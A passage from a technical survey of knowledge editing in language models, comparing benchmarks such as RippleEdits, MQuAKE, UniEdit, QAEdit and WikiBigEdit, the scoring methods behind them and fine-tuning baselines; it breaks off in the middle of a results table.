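In a companion paper, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5-27B edit itself. The model can read its weights and hidden states, run code and request 20 test runs, but it can't use gradients. On 490 held-out mathematics problems with eight answers each, its first submitted edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%. A later series of eight sessions added a check on reserved problems before each decision to submit. The model withdrew its edit in five of them, and its best edit reached 63.8%.

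Every session started from the original weights, so later edits didn't build on earlier ones, although the paper presents the series as a model that keeps improving.

To detect side effects, a paired test has to include questions that the original model answers correctly. One of the smaller models in the same family, with 9 billion parameters, tested its edit only on problems it had already got wrong, so the test could not reveal a loss of accuracy. The model submitted the edit, and its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

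Another experiment shows that unnecessary changes can weaken a repair. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of the 27B model with noise, which reduced its accuracy to zero. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and limited its largest weights, but it did the same to 19 healthy matrices. The repaired copy reached 33.0% accuracy. When the researchers applied only the change to the faulty matrix, it reached 55.0%, close to the original model's 58.5%. The model's own tests compared the repaired copy with the damaged one, so they showed a large improvement but didn't reveal the harm from the other 19 changes.

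#### Size of the edits and tests for side effects

The three projects report the size of their edits differently (accuracy in per cent):

| Edit | What changed | Main result | Other tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 131,072 weights (0.016%) | MATH-500: 7.9 → 48.1 | GSM8K: 13.8 → 67.1; IFEval: 21.0 → 62.3 |
| Keel, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22.67 million weights (about 3%) | Six image benchmarks: 48.2 → 51.9 | Finding buttons on a screen: up 6.5 points |
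| Keel, Qwen3.5-2B | 2.46 million weights (about 0.1%) | Six image benchmarks: 65.2 → 70.4 | Finding buttons on a screen: up 17.1 points |
| Self-edit, Qwen3.5-27B, first submitted | Two matrices, by 0.6% and 0.1% of their norm | Mathematics: 57.2 → 58.3 | None in the main results |
| Self-edit, Qwen3.5-27B, best | One bias setting in every linear-attention layer | Mathematics: 57.2 → 63.8 | None in the main results |

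The number of weights an edit changes is a poor measure of how selective it is. Keel's edit to the smaller model changes about 170 times as many weights as the MIT edit, but only because removing one direction from a matrix slightly alters nearly every entry. A second round of Keel changed just six numbers, which control how quickly the influence of earlier text fades in parts of the model, and raised average accuracy by another 1.5 points.

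*Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) objects that researchers have judged edits only by their effect on the target behaviour. The MIT results on IFEval are a partial exception, but a model that stops looping will probably improve on almost any test, which could mask damage elsewhere. A better test would compare the original and edited models only on questions where the original didn't loop.

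It is also unclear how often agents can do this. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several agents on 42 tasks and found that the best could read small networks and write working control policies (networks that choose actions) without running them. But they could not yet patch language models or distinguish an impossible edit from a hard one. The successful repairs all involved models that had an obvious failure and that the agents could run repeatedly.

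Agents sometimes build something close to a gate into the shared weights. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) asked agents to make a model perform a task without the usual examples in its prompt. In the sparsest edits, the agents took MLP units that were almost always inactive and made them respond to the format of the task's prompts. This usually left perplexity on other text unchanged but, as with GRACE, the model did worse when the prompt was reworded.

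## Facts that follow from an edit: RippleEdits, MQuAKE and UniEdit

An edited model can answer every rewording of the edit prompt correctly and still contradict itself. If an edit changes a person's employer, the city where that person works may have to change too, but their birthplace should not. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects and score how well a model handles them as portability. RippleEdits, MQuAKE and UniEdit all build their test questions from Wikidata, which stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami).

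### RippleEdits: six kinds of question about one edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits. One of its edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and the benchmark's six criteria lead to these questions:

| Criterion | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
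| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

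The results tables cover 4,000 edits: 2,000 facts that had recently entered Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues wrote a template and logical rules by hand for each of 54 relations. They scored only successful edits, and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit.

Even so, the weight editors of the time (MEND, ROME and MEMIT) averaged only 38% to 66%, depending on the model. On GPT-2 XL, ROME passed 26.5% of the logical generalization tests and about 38% of each kind of compositional test. It preserved only 37.6% of the other facts about the edited subject, which fits the overfitting that EVOKE later measured. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" worked much better, beating ROME by 29 points on average with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

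In a sample of 200 failures with ROME on LLaMA, the model avoided answering in 45%, wrote something wrong or irrelevant in 34.5%, and kept its old answer in only 20.5%. An edit that fails to update related facts can therefore still damage them.

### MQuAKE: questions with several steps

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, test consequences with questions that pass through a chain of facts. One record asks in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. It contains two edits, one to the creator of the film *WALL-E* and one to the headquarters of the University of Glasgow:

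| Step | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Creator of *WALL-E* | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
| That person's employer | Pixar | University of Glasgow |
| Headquarters of that employer | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

The model has to combine both edits with the fact, which neither mentions, that Watt worked for the University of Glasgow. In their original results, Zhong, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-J answered 43.4% of such questions correctly before editing, but gave the new answer to only 7.6% after edits with ROME.

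This is partly because ROME takes its key from the subject's name. The question never names the University of Glasgow, so its text doesn't produce the key for the second edit. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* adds that models look up such unnamed subjects in deeper MLP layers than these editors usually change.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues proposed an alternative, MeLLo, which keeps the edits in an external memory. It prompts the model to work through the question and revise its answers to agree with the facts retrieved from that memory.

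### The errors in MQuAKE

MQuAKE became the standard test of multi-step editing, and most later methods reported results on a 3,000-case subset of its counterfactual questions. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQuAKE-Remastered*, audited this subset and found five kinds of error:

| Error | Example | Cases affected, out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| An edit changes the answer to an unedited case | One case makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, while another relies on his real citizenship | 2,013 with 100 edited cases |
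| An edit changes the answer to another edited case | A step that one case edits keeps its old answer in another | 998 with all cases edited |
| Two edits contradict each other | The Ford Mustang's maker becomes Nintendo in one case and Fiat in two others | 3 |
| The question leaves out a step | "What religion is Albert Mohler associated with?" should ask about his employer's religion | 672 |
| Duplicate cases | | 4 |

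The audit's 76% figure applies to unedited cases in MQuAKE-T, a companion set of 1,868 real changes. Most published evaluations tested only the edited cases, so this error didn't affect their scores. But the 998 conflicts between edited cases affected scores whenever an evaluator loaded all the edits together.

Zhong, Lu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the questions, and they removed contradictions and duplicates. To handle the remaining conflicts, their software hides any edit that would interfere with the case being tested. The available edits therefore differ slightly from question to question, which is possible only for methods that keep edits in a memory. Editors that change weights need a separate, smaller version of the dataset.

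Scores before and after the correction are available for only two methods, MeLLo and the auditors' own GWalk. Both used Vicuna-7B, with 1,000 edited cases on the counterfactual subset and all cases edited on MQuAKE-T (accuracy in per cent):

| Method | Counterfactual, original | Counterfactual, corrected | MQuAKE-T, original | MQuAKE-T, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 14.4 | 14.6 | 30.8 | 44.4 |
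| GWalk | 36.1 | 57.4 | 46.4 | 54.9 |

The correction did not change their order, but it doubled GWalk's lead on the counterfactual questions and reduced it on MQuAKE-T. The audit gives other methods' scores only on the corrected data, so it is unknown whether the correction changed their rankings.

Those scores do show a problem with PokeMQA, which trains some of its components on MQuAKE cases outside the 3,000. With every case edited, it correctly answered 30.8% of the edited questions from its training portion but only 3.3% of those in the test portion. The test questions are somewhat harder, since GWalk, which needs no training, scored 62.1% and 44.6% on the same two groups. But PokeMQA's drop is proportionally far larger, so it had probably learned patterns specific to its training cases. MQuAKE has only 37 relations, which makes such patterns easy to learn.

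### UniEdit: sampling the facts around an edit

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UniEdit*, built a much broader benchmark, with 311,000 records from 25 fields of knowledge. Its edits are true facts from Wikidata. To keep the subjects varied, the sampler lowers an entity's chance of selection if it resembles those already chosen:

$$p_i \propto \frac{f(e_i)}{\gamma^{\,\psi(e_i,\,S)}}$$

Here $f(e_i)$ measures how relevant entity $e_i$ is to the field, $\psi$ measures its similarity to the set $S$ of entities chosen so far, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

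UniEdit then builds two test questions around each edit:

1. For the question that the edit should affect, it starts from the edited fact. For the locality question, it starts from a different fact, which may share the edit's subject, relation or object, or may be unrelated.
2. It adds neighbouring facts to form a chain.
3. It picks one entity in the chain as the answer, and checks that the intermediate steps don't have several possible values.
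4. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, turns the chain into a sentence.

The resulting questions cover rewordings, other names for the subject or object, chains of several facts, and reversed relations. If an edit gives clavaldehyde's chemical formula, a reversed question gives the formula and asks for the substance. Another type asks whether two descriptions refer to the same thing. The locality questions include other facts about the subject, the same relation for other subjects, and facts that share the edit's object. A question can combine several of these features.

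UniEdit's "generality" score therefore mixes generalization with portability. On Llama 3.1 8B, the unedited model already scored 51.8%, probably in part because it had already learned some of the facts. ROME scored 51.4% and GRACE 51.9%, so neither helped. SERAC reached 83.7% and in-context editing 89.5%, but their locality was 84.3% and 80.8%, compared with nearly 100% for GRACE. Combining several kinds of inference in one question usually lowered generality but often left locality unchanged or raised it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a more complex locality question overlaps less with the edit.

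### The same editors on four datasets

In December 2025, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* compared the same editors on all four datasets. The table shows generality on Qwen3-8B, in per cent. zsRE and CounterFact test generality with rewordings, MQuAKE with multi-step questions, and UniEdit with a mixture.

| Editor | zsRE | CounterFact | MQuAKE | UniEdit |
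|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 2.3 | 25.0 | 45.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 85.3 | 45.0 | 23.5 | 64.2 |
| GRACE | 38.0 | 2.3 | 25.9 | 64.1 |
| MEND | 96.3 | 45.4 | 38.4 | 71.2 |
| SERAC | 89.9 | 41.6 | 14.7 | 81.8 |
| SERAC, with extra examples | 97.5 | 76.0 | 46.8 | 83.8 |
| IBKE, with extra examples | 97.2 | 84.3 | 88.8 | 96.2 |

AlphaEdit's score falls from 85.3% on zsRE to 23.5% on MQuAKE. Testing the consequences of edits doesn't explain the whole drop, because MQuAKE's edits are also false, which makes them harder to make. CounterFact is a fairer comparison because its edits are false too. AlphaEdit raised the unedited model's score by 43 points on CounterFact but lowered it slightly on MQuAKE. Its edits evidently work for many rewordings but for hardly any multi-step questions.

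The scoring is also generous, because it counts an answer token as correct if it is among the model's top five predictions. This helps explain why the unedited model scores as high as 45.7%.

IBKE, the paper's own editor, compresses the gradient of an edit into a short representation before using it to change the weights. Like MEND and SERAC, it trained on UniEdit, so all three had an advantage on that dataset. Adding 512 training examples from each of the other datasets raised its MQuAKE score from 47.9% to 88.8%. Some of that gain may come from training on MQuAKE's few relations, as with PokeMQA. The comparison has no locality score for MQuAKE, so it can't show whether the higher score came with more unintended changes to other facts.

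### Editing a fact together with its neighbourhood

An editor can change all the consequences of an edit together if they are known in advance. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) began by measuring the effects of editing only single facts in GPT-J, using five editors. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, but the edits also damaged 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

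Their editor, JNO, uses logical rules to list related facts that should change and collects others that should not. It then chooses a value $v_i$ for each fact to be changed, including the edit itself, by minimizing

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) \;+\; \alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\,\|v_i - Wk_i\|^2 \;+\; \beta\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\|v_i - v_j\|^2$$

The terms have these purposes:

- The first makes each value produce its new answer $o_i^*$.
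- The second limits the change to each value. The limit is tighter if the fact's key $k_i$ resembles the key of a fact to be preserved, with $d_i$ as the highest such similarity.
- The third keeps two values close together if their keys are close. The weight $s_{ij}$ is roughly one over the squared distance between the keys. Sending similar keys to very different values would require a large weight change.

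Before changing any weights, JNO checks whether the planned values produce the new answers. If the main edit or more than one of the related facts fails, JNO rejects the request. Otherwise, it applies the plan with AlphaEdit's null-space update.

Huang and colleagues made 839 sequential RippleEdits requests to Llama 3 8B. SAKE is the steering editor whose gate MEGA borrowed. Reasoning here means questions that combine the edit with other facts (all figures in per cent):

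| Editor | Reliability | Logical generalization | Reasoning | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| SAKE | 99.1 | 62.5 | 49.3 | 66.4 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
| JNO without the check | 98.9 | 66.4 | 52.5 | 67.7 | 66.5 | 57.2 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

The ablations support the design. Removing the second term lowered relation specificity by 16.3 points and preservation by 19.2. Removing the third lowered each of the three scores for consequences by more than 10 points.

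The check rejected 3.7% of requests but raised every score except reliability by at least 5.6 points, which is more than the rejections alone can explain. The rejected edits would most likely also have damaged facts belonging to other requests in the sequence.

All the editors in this comparison received the lists of related facts, and the baselines edited those facts too. The test therefore measures how well an editor can make a set of coordinated changes more than whether a model works out the consequences of one new fact by itself. Huang and colleagues suggest that future tests hold back some of the facts that ought to change.

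### Which other facts should change?

Every ripple test assumes that an edit has a definite set of consequences. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) question this in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. They describe editing as a form of belief revision, the problem of how a rational person should change their other beliefs after accepting a new one. Philosophers have studied this problem for decades without reaching a general solution. In a classic example from W. V. Quine, we suppose that the composers Bizet and Verdi were compatriots. Either both were French or both were Italian, and the supposition doesn't determine which.

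The same difficulty arises in RippleEdits' example of relation specificity, where giving Prince a new sibling, Carminowe, should not change Prince's mother. But Cohen and colleagues also give a logical rule that a person has the same mother as their sibling, so Prince should get Carminowe's mother. A model could instead give Carminowe Prince's mother, or treat the two as half-brothers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

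One reply is to test only logical consequences, which excludes vague questions such as whether someone with a new employer is likely to move house. But logic only rules out combinations of beliefs and doesn't determine which belief to give up. MQuAKE gets a unique answer by keeping every unedited Wikidata fact fixed. For example, after one edit, James Watt, who died in 1819, is the creator of a 2008 film and still works for the University of Glasgow. This is a reasonable convention for a test, but it would also be reasonable for a model to respond that the dates conflict.

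Using true edits is a better reply. If someone has really changed jobs, there is a fact about where they now work, even if Wikidata doesn't record it. RippleEdits' recent facts, MQuAKE-T and UniEdit all use true edits. This fits the main practical use of editing, which is to correct a model that is wrong or out of date, and means the philosophical problem applies mostly to counterfactual edits.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues took a third approach and built an artificial world in which the right response to an edit can be calculated. They trained a small language model on text generated from Wikidata-style facts, then compared its probabilities after an edit with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The edited model fell short of this standard on related facts. The method can test consequences that are only probable, but it requires a world simple enough to describe completely.

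### Why a narrow gate blocks consequences

Ripple effects are a problem for editors with gates. Suppose an edit changes the creator of *WALL-E*. A question about the city where the creator's employer is headquartered should get a new answer, but a question about the film's running time should not. Both questions mention *WALL-E*, and neither is a rewording of the edit. A gate that accepts only close matches will block both, and one that accepts anything about the film will let both through. The edit should apply only when the answer depends on the creator, and similarity doesn't measure that.

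GRACE scored 25.9% on MQuAKE, almost the same as the unedited model, probably because its narrow gate stayed closed on nearly every multi-step question. SERAC scored 14.7%, below the unedited model, so its gate must have opened on some questions that its smaller counterfactual model then answered worse. That smaller model sees only one edit and may not know the other facts in the chain.

GWalk avoids much of this conflict by checking for an edit at each step. For the *WALL-E* question, it would proceed as follows:

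1. Identify the subject, *WALL-E*, and split the question into three relations: creator, employer and headquarters.
2. Look up the creator of *WALL-E* among the stored edits, and find James Watt.
3. Look up Watt's employer. No edit matches, so the language model answers "University of Glasgow" from its own knowledge.
4. Look up the headquarters of the University of Glasgow, and find Beijing.

Each lookup can be strict because it only has to recognize one subject and one relation. Chaining these lookups produces the facts that follow from an edit, so the gate doesn't have to apply the edit to a wide range of queries.

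However, errors accumulate along the chain. If each step were correct 95% of the time, the model would answer a four-step question correctly only about 81% of the time. Li, Tian and colleagues, in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning*, call such fixed sequences of steps brittle for this reason. The method also depends on finding the right steps. If an edit changes someone's employer and a user asks which city that person works in, the model can look up the edit only if it recognizes that the answer depends on the employer, which the question doesn't mention.

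## QAEdit: what happens when the edited model must answer freely

An edited model has to state a new fact correctly before it can get the fact's consequences right. Most editors' apparent near-perfect success at this depends on how it is scored. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) rescored six editors the way researchers normally score question answering. On QAEdit, a new dataset built for the paper, average success fell from about 96% to 38.5%.

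### The questions in QAEdit

QAEdit has 19,249 questions from three existing datasets: 11,313 from TriviaQA, 4,326 from SimpleQA, and 3,610 from Natural Questions, whose questions are real Google searches. The new answers are true, and Yang, Sun and colleagues edited a model only on questions it had answered wrongly. This left between 10,213 and 12,715 edits per model. One record looks like this:

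- Edit: "To whom was Grete Stern married?", with the new answer Horacio Coppola.
- Rewording: "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?"
- Unrelated question: "When was the clock tower built in London?" (1859).

GPT-4 wrote the rewordings and picked out the subject of each question, which ROME and MEMIT need. The unrelated questions were drawn at random from zsRE.

### Two ways of scoring the same edit

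The usual scoring and the stricter one differ in four respects:

| | Usual scoring | Stricter scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question alone | "Please answer the question:", then the question after "Q:" and an empty "A:" |
| Decoding | Teacher forcing | The model continues from its own words |
| Stopping point | The length of the correct answer | A full stop, a new line or the model's own end marker |
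| Judgement | Share of matching tokens | GPT-4o-mini marks the answer correct or incorrect |

For a correct answer $y$ with $n$ tokens, the usual score is

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_w p_{\theta'}(w \mid x_e, y_{<t}) = y_t\}$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the correct earlier tokens. In free generation, the model's own earlier tokens take their place. If every prediction is right with teacher forcing, a model that always picks the likeliest token will also write those $n$ tokens by itself. The two methods therefore differ only after a mistake, when teacher forcing puts the model back on track and it can still earn credit for the remaining tokens.

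Even an unedited model gets a lot of this partial credit. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an unedited 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on zsRE questions. It scored 45.7% with teacher forcing, but only 18.1% of its freely written answers matched the target answer exactly. A score of around 40% with teacher forcing can therefore mean that an edit had no effect.

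Teacher forcing remains popular partly because it is fast. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that a single pass through the model produces all the predictions. In a timing comparison by Gu and colleagues, teacher forcing took 0.05 minutes, compared with 1.82 minutes for free generation. Scoring with a language model as judge would have taken almost 11 hours without parallel requests.

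### Single edits under both kinds of scoring

Yang, Sun and colleagues made each edit on a fresh copy of the model. The figures below show Llama 2's reliability, in per cent, first under the usual scoring and then under the stricter one. FT-M fine-tunes one MLP layer on the tokens of the answer. ROME here is the corrected version, R-ROME.

| Editor | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
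| FT-M | 100 → 56.2 | 100 → 86.7 | 100 → 61.1 |
| MEND | 96.7 → 28.8 | 99.7 → 47.8 | 94.2 → 33.3 |
| ROME | 96.4 → 74.1 | 99.6 → 83.6 | 95.5 → 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 95.0 → 68.5 | 99.7 → 79.7 | 92.9 → 55.2 |
| GRACE | 98.6 → 3.3 | 99.8 → 1.3 | 98.3 → 1.2 |
| WISE | 99.9 → 13.9 | 99.9 → 52.1 | 99.8 → 21.6 |

Little of the drop comes from the new questions, since scores also fell on the two older datasets. Under the stricter evaluation, reliability averaged over three models was 43.8% on zsRE and 38.9% on QAEdit.

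GRACE and WISE, the two editors with a gate, fell furthest on zsRE and QAEdit. Their locality after a single edit stayed at 87% or more in every test, and at 100% for GRACE, but this is less impressive if the edit rarely takes effect.

### One factor at a time

To find the cause, Yang, Sun and colleagues changed the four factors one by one, using Llama 3 and 3,000 QAEdit questions. In each cell below, the first figure is reliability for the bare question, and the second is for the question with the instruction in front (in per cent):

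| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, matching tokens | 100 / 93.7 | 98.5 / 93.0 | 96.5 / 90.7 | 99.8 / 41.2 | 90.8 / 83.8 |
| Free generation, matching tokens | 100 / 80.0 | 96.7 / 85.1 | 92.9 / 78.6 | 99.6 / 3.6 | 76.5 / 59.2 |
| Free generation cut to the right length, judge | 100 / 75.1 | 95.4 / 78.3 | 88.6 / 70.4 | 99.2 / 0.3 | 70.0 / 48.2 |
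| Free generation in full, judge | 20.2 / 52.8 | 47.8 / 55.6 | 46.1 / 52.9 | 30.1 / 0.0 | 4.6 / 10.8 |

For the bare question, most of the loss comes in the last row, when the model has to decide for itself where to stop. FT-M's answers are all correct at the expected length, but the judge accepts only 20.2% of them in full. Yang, Sun and colleagues give three examples of answers that start correctly and then run on:

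- Asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, the model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times in a row.
- Asked for the first lady nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, it gave the expected answer, Mary Kom, but added that she was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics.
- Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, it wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

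The third kind of failure is the most serious because it turns the expected answer into nonsense, while a reader would still learn the answer from the first two. But the judge's instructions list a repeated answer as an example of an incorrect one, so the first kind would also count as a complete failure. Yang, Sun and colleagues don't report how common each kind was, so the share of failures that would mislead a user is unknown.

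Gu and colleagues object to the judge for a related reason. Most correct answers have fewer than five tokens, and they argue that comparing them with far longer outputs biases the judgement. This objection applies to the last row of the table but not to the row above it, where the judge receives only as many tokens as the correct answer has.

#### Failure to stop or a closed gate

An instruction makes the start of the answer worse but often helps the model stop. With one, FT-M's score drops from 100% to 75.1% when answers are cut to length but rises from 20.2% to 52.8% when they aren't. Presumably the "Q:" and "A:" format encourages a short answer followed by a new line.

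GRACE fails for a different reason. With the instruction, only 0.3% of its answers are correct even at the right length, so failure to stop explains almost none of its errors. Yang, Sun and colleagues say that GRACE and WISE do badly mainly because they add errors after a correct answer, but their own test contradicts this for GRACE. The edited question ended in a question mark but the new prompt ends in "A:", so the hidden state of its last token probably falls outside GRACE's radius. If so, the gate stays closed and the model gives its old answer. GRACE's 41.2% with teacher forcing fits this explanation, since an unedited model would score about the same.

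WISE seems to lose points mostly because it fails to stop. At the right answer length, the instruction lowers its score by 22 points, about as much as it lowers the scores of FT-M and ROME, which have no gate. Letting the answer run on lowers WISE's score by another 37 points. Training on a target with an end marker might recover some of those 37 points, but it wouldn't make GRACE's gate open.

The difference between these failures also explains why other tests of free generation rated GRACE so highly. HoReN cut answers to the expected length, and He and colleagues looked for the expected text anywhere in the first 30 tokens, so neither test penalized extra text after the answer as heavily. To interpret a score, a reader therefore needs to know the prompt and the stopping rule as well as whether the model generated freely.

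### A sequence of 1,000 edits

Yang, Sun and colleagues also made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another. The table shows how the scores changed from the usual scoring to the stricter one (in per cent):

| Editor | Llama 2 reliability | Llama 2 locality | Llama 3 reliability | Llama 3 locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 97.3 → 53.1 | 42.0 → 7.2 | 92.5 → 22.9 | 12.7 → 0.4 |
| ROME | 11.4 → 0.1 | 2.8 → 0.1 | 3.4 → 0.1 | 2.0 → 0.0 |
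| MEMIT | 5.7 → 0.2 | 3.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| GRACE | 37.0 → 1.5 | 100 → 100 | 36.8 → 2.2 | 100 → 100 |
| WISE | 80.2 → 19.5 | 67.6 → 18.4 | 52.6 → 7.2 | 74.3 → 10.4 |

MEND scored zero throughout. Excluding FT-M, the editors' average reliability under the stricter evaluation was about 3%. The paper reports this average as 9.3%, but that figure includes FT-M. FT-M averaged 40.5% over three models but lost nearly all its locality.

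GRACE scored 37% with the usual scoring, which suggests that hardly any edits took effect, even for the exact prompt. It did far better in the tests by Wang and colleagues, so the settings probably differed.

The WISE results are more informative about selectivity. On zsRE, WISE kept 100% locality with Llama 2 after 1,000 edits, even under the stricter scoring. On QAEdit it kept 18.4%. The two tests used different edits but drew their unrelated questions from the same zsRE collection. A gate can tell zsRE's edits from these questions by style alone, because the edits are formulaic and the questions are ordinary search queries. QAEdit's edits include such queries too, which probably makes WISE's task much harder.

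Larger batches didn't solve the problem. MEMIT did best with all 1,000 edits in one batch and FT-M did best with one edit at a time, but neither reached 30% on Llama 3.

### Fine-tuning reconsidered

FT-M's relative success was unexpected because fine-tuning had long been a weak baseline. But *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) had already found that ordinary fine-tuning could match or beat specialized editors when making many edits at once. This required two small changes, one of which was to train only on the tokens of the new answer.

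In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) blame fine-tuning's poor editing results on how editing papers had implemented it. These papers trained on one edit until the model had learned it, then moved on and never returned, which Yang, Tang and colleagues call depth-first training. Normal fine-tuning is breadth-first, passing through the whole dataset several times. The common baseline FT-L also takes its training signal from a single token position, so it can't properly learn longer answers.

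Changing only the training order, from depth-first to breadth-first, had a large effect. With 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, FT-M's reliability rose from 75.3% to 99.7% and its generalization from 67.2% to 91.8%. The reliability of AdaLoRA, which trains small low-rank adapters, rose from 3.8% to 90.5%. After depth-first training, the model retained 51% of the first 200 edits and 96% of the last 200. After five breadth-first passes, it retained at least 97% of each group of 200.

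These scores use the same stricter scoring as *The Mirage*, except that Yang, Tang and colleagues added an end marker to the training answers for every editor so that the model could learn to stop. The marker alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. On Mistral 7B, depth-first FT-M had 46.5% reliability on zsRE without the marker in the earlier paper, and 41.1% with it in the later one. On CounterFact, reliability was 53.8% without the marker and 59.7% with it. Breadth-first training then raised reliability on both datasets to about 100%.

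Their own editor, LocFT-BF, trains breadth-first with larger batches and changes only one part of the model. For Llama 3, this is the second MLP matrix in layer 22, chosen after trying 160 locations. Editing almost any location gave near-perfect reliability, which is further evidence that we can infer little about where a fact is stored from a successful edit.

The following scores are for 3,000 edits to Llama 3, with reliability and generalization in the first three columns. General ability is the average over five tests of knowledge, language and mathematics after the zsRE edits (all figures in per cent):

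| Editor | zsRE | CounterFact | WikiBigEdit | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 57.3 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 / 23.3 | 71.9 / 48.5 | 10.8 / 10.8 | 25.7 |
| WISE | 4.2 / 3.5 | 19.8 / 13.1 | 30.3 / 27.0 | – |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 / 40.6 | 94.3 / 39.9 | 64.7 / 51.2 | 54.7 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 / 59.4 | 65.3 / 33.2 | 71.1 / 63.3 | 57.4 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 / 22.7 | 68.3 / 31.2 | 72.7 / 65.4 | 55.9 |
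| LocFT-BF | 99.0 / 75.8 | 99.7 / 33.2 | 98.9 / 73.8 | 57.0 |

An edited model can therefore answer freely, follow an instruction and stop in the right place. WISE scores very low even with the end marker, but this is after 3,000 edits, when forgetting and routing errors could explain much of the result. It therefore doesn't show whether the marker would fix WISE's single edits.

LocFT-BF generalizes less well than MEMIT and AlphaEdit on the version of CounterFact used here, which puts irrelevant text before the original prompt. MEMIT and AlphaEdit train with random text in front of each edit. Training LocFT-BF the same way raised its generalization from 33.2% to 50.9%.

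The largest test made 100,000 zsRE edits to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Reliability was 99.8%, generalization was 57.6%, and general ability fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. Yang, Tang and colleagues call these sequential edits, but breadth-first training goes through all of them repeatedly. To make a new edit, the operator adds it to the stored set and trains again. At the 0.27 seconds per edit measured for Llama 3, training on 100,000 stored edits would take about seven and a half hours, so new requests would have to wait for a periodic update. Waiting is reasonable for many uses, but training on all the edits together is easier than making each edit once without returning to earlier ones.

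The paper also does not report locality. Yang, Tang and colleagues measured general ability instead, which they consider a more rigorous test of side effects. But a model can keep its score on mathematics and translation while giving Grete Stern's husband as the answer to questions about other people's husbands. In KLOD's comparison, LocFT-BF's locality collapsed on CounterFact. There is little evidence that the better training that made fine-tuning reliable has also made it selective.

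### WikiBigEdit: half a million real changes

*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tested editing methods on a much longer stream of real updates. Its benchmark, WikiBigEdit, compares successive Wikidata snapshots from February to July 2024 and turns new or changed facts into 506,035 question-answer pairs, which arrive in eight batches of 26,790 to 121,754.

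Language models generated the questions, a rewording of each one, and a version in the voice of a character such as a pirate, a detective or a caveman. Each update also has a question about a similar fact that the edit should not change. About 3.9% of the updates could be combined into two-step questions, such as one that links podcasts to the iPod they are named after and then to Apple.

Thede and colleagues compared editors with two ordinary alternatives. The first, retrieval, stores every question and answer and puts the two most similar pairs into the prompt. The second, continued fine-tuning, trains a small adapter for ten passes over each batch. In one version of fine-tuning, they merged the result with the previous weights after every batch:

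$$W_{\text{merged}} = 0.75\,W_{\text{previous}} + 0.25\,W_{\text{adapted}}$$

ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates, for the reasons already discussed for long edit sequences. WISE kept up with retrieval for fewer than 500 updates, then declined until it was no better than the unedited model by about 10,000. The alternatives lasted through all eight batches. These are average accuracies for Llama 2, in per cent:

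| Method | Updated facts | Rewordings | Characters | Two-step questions | Similar facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 47.7 | 41.2 | 43.9 | 48.6 |
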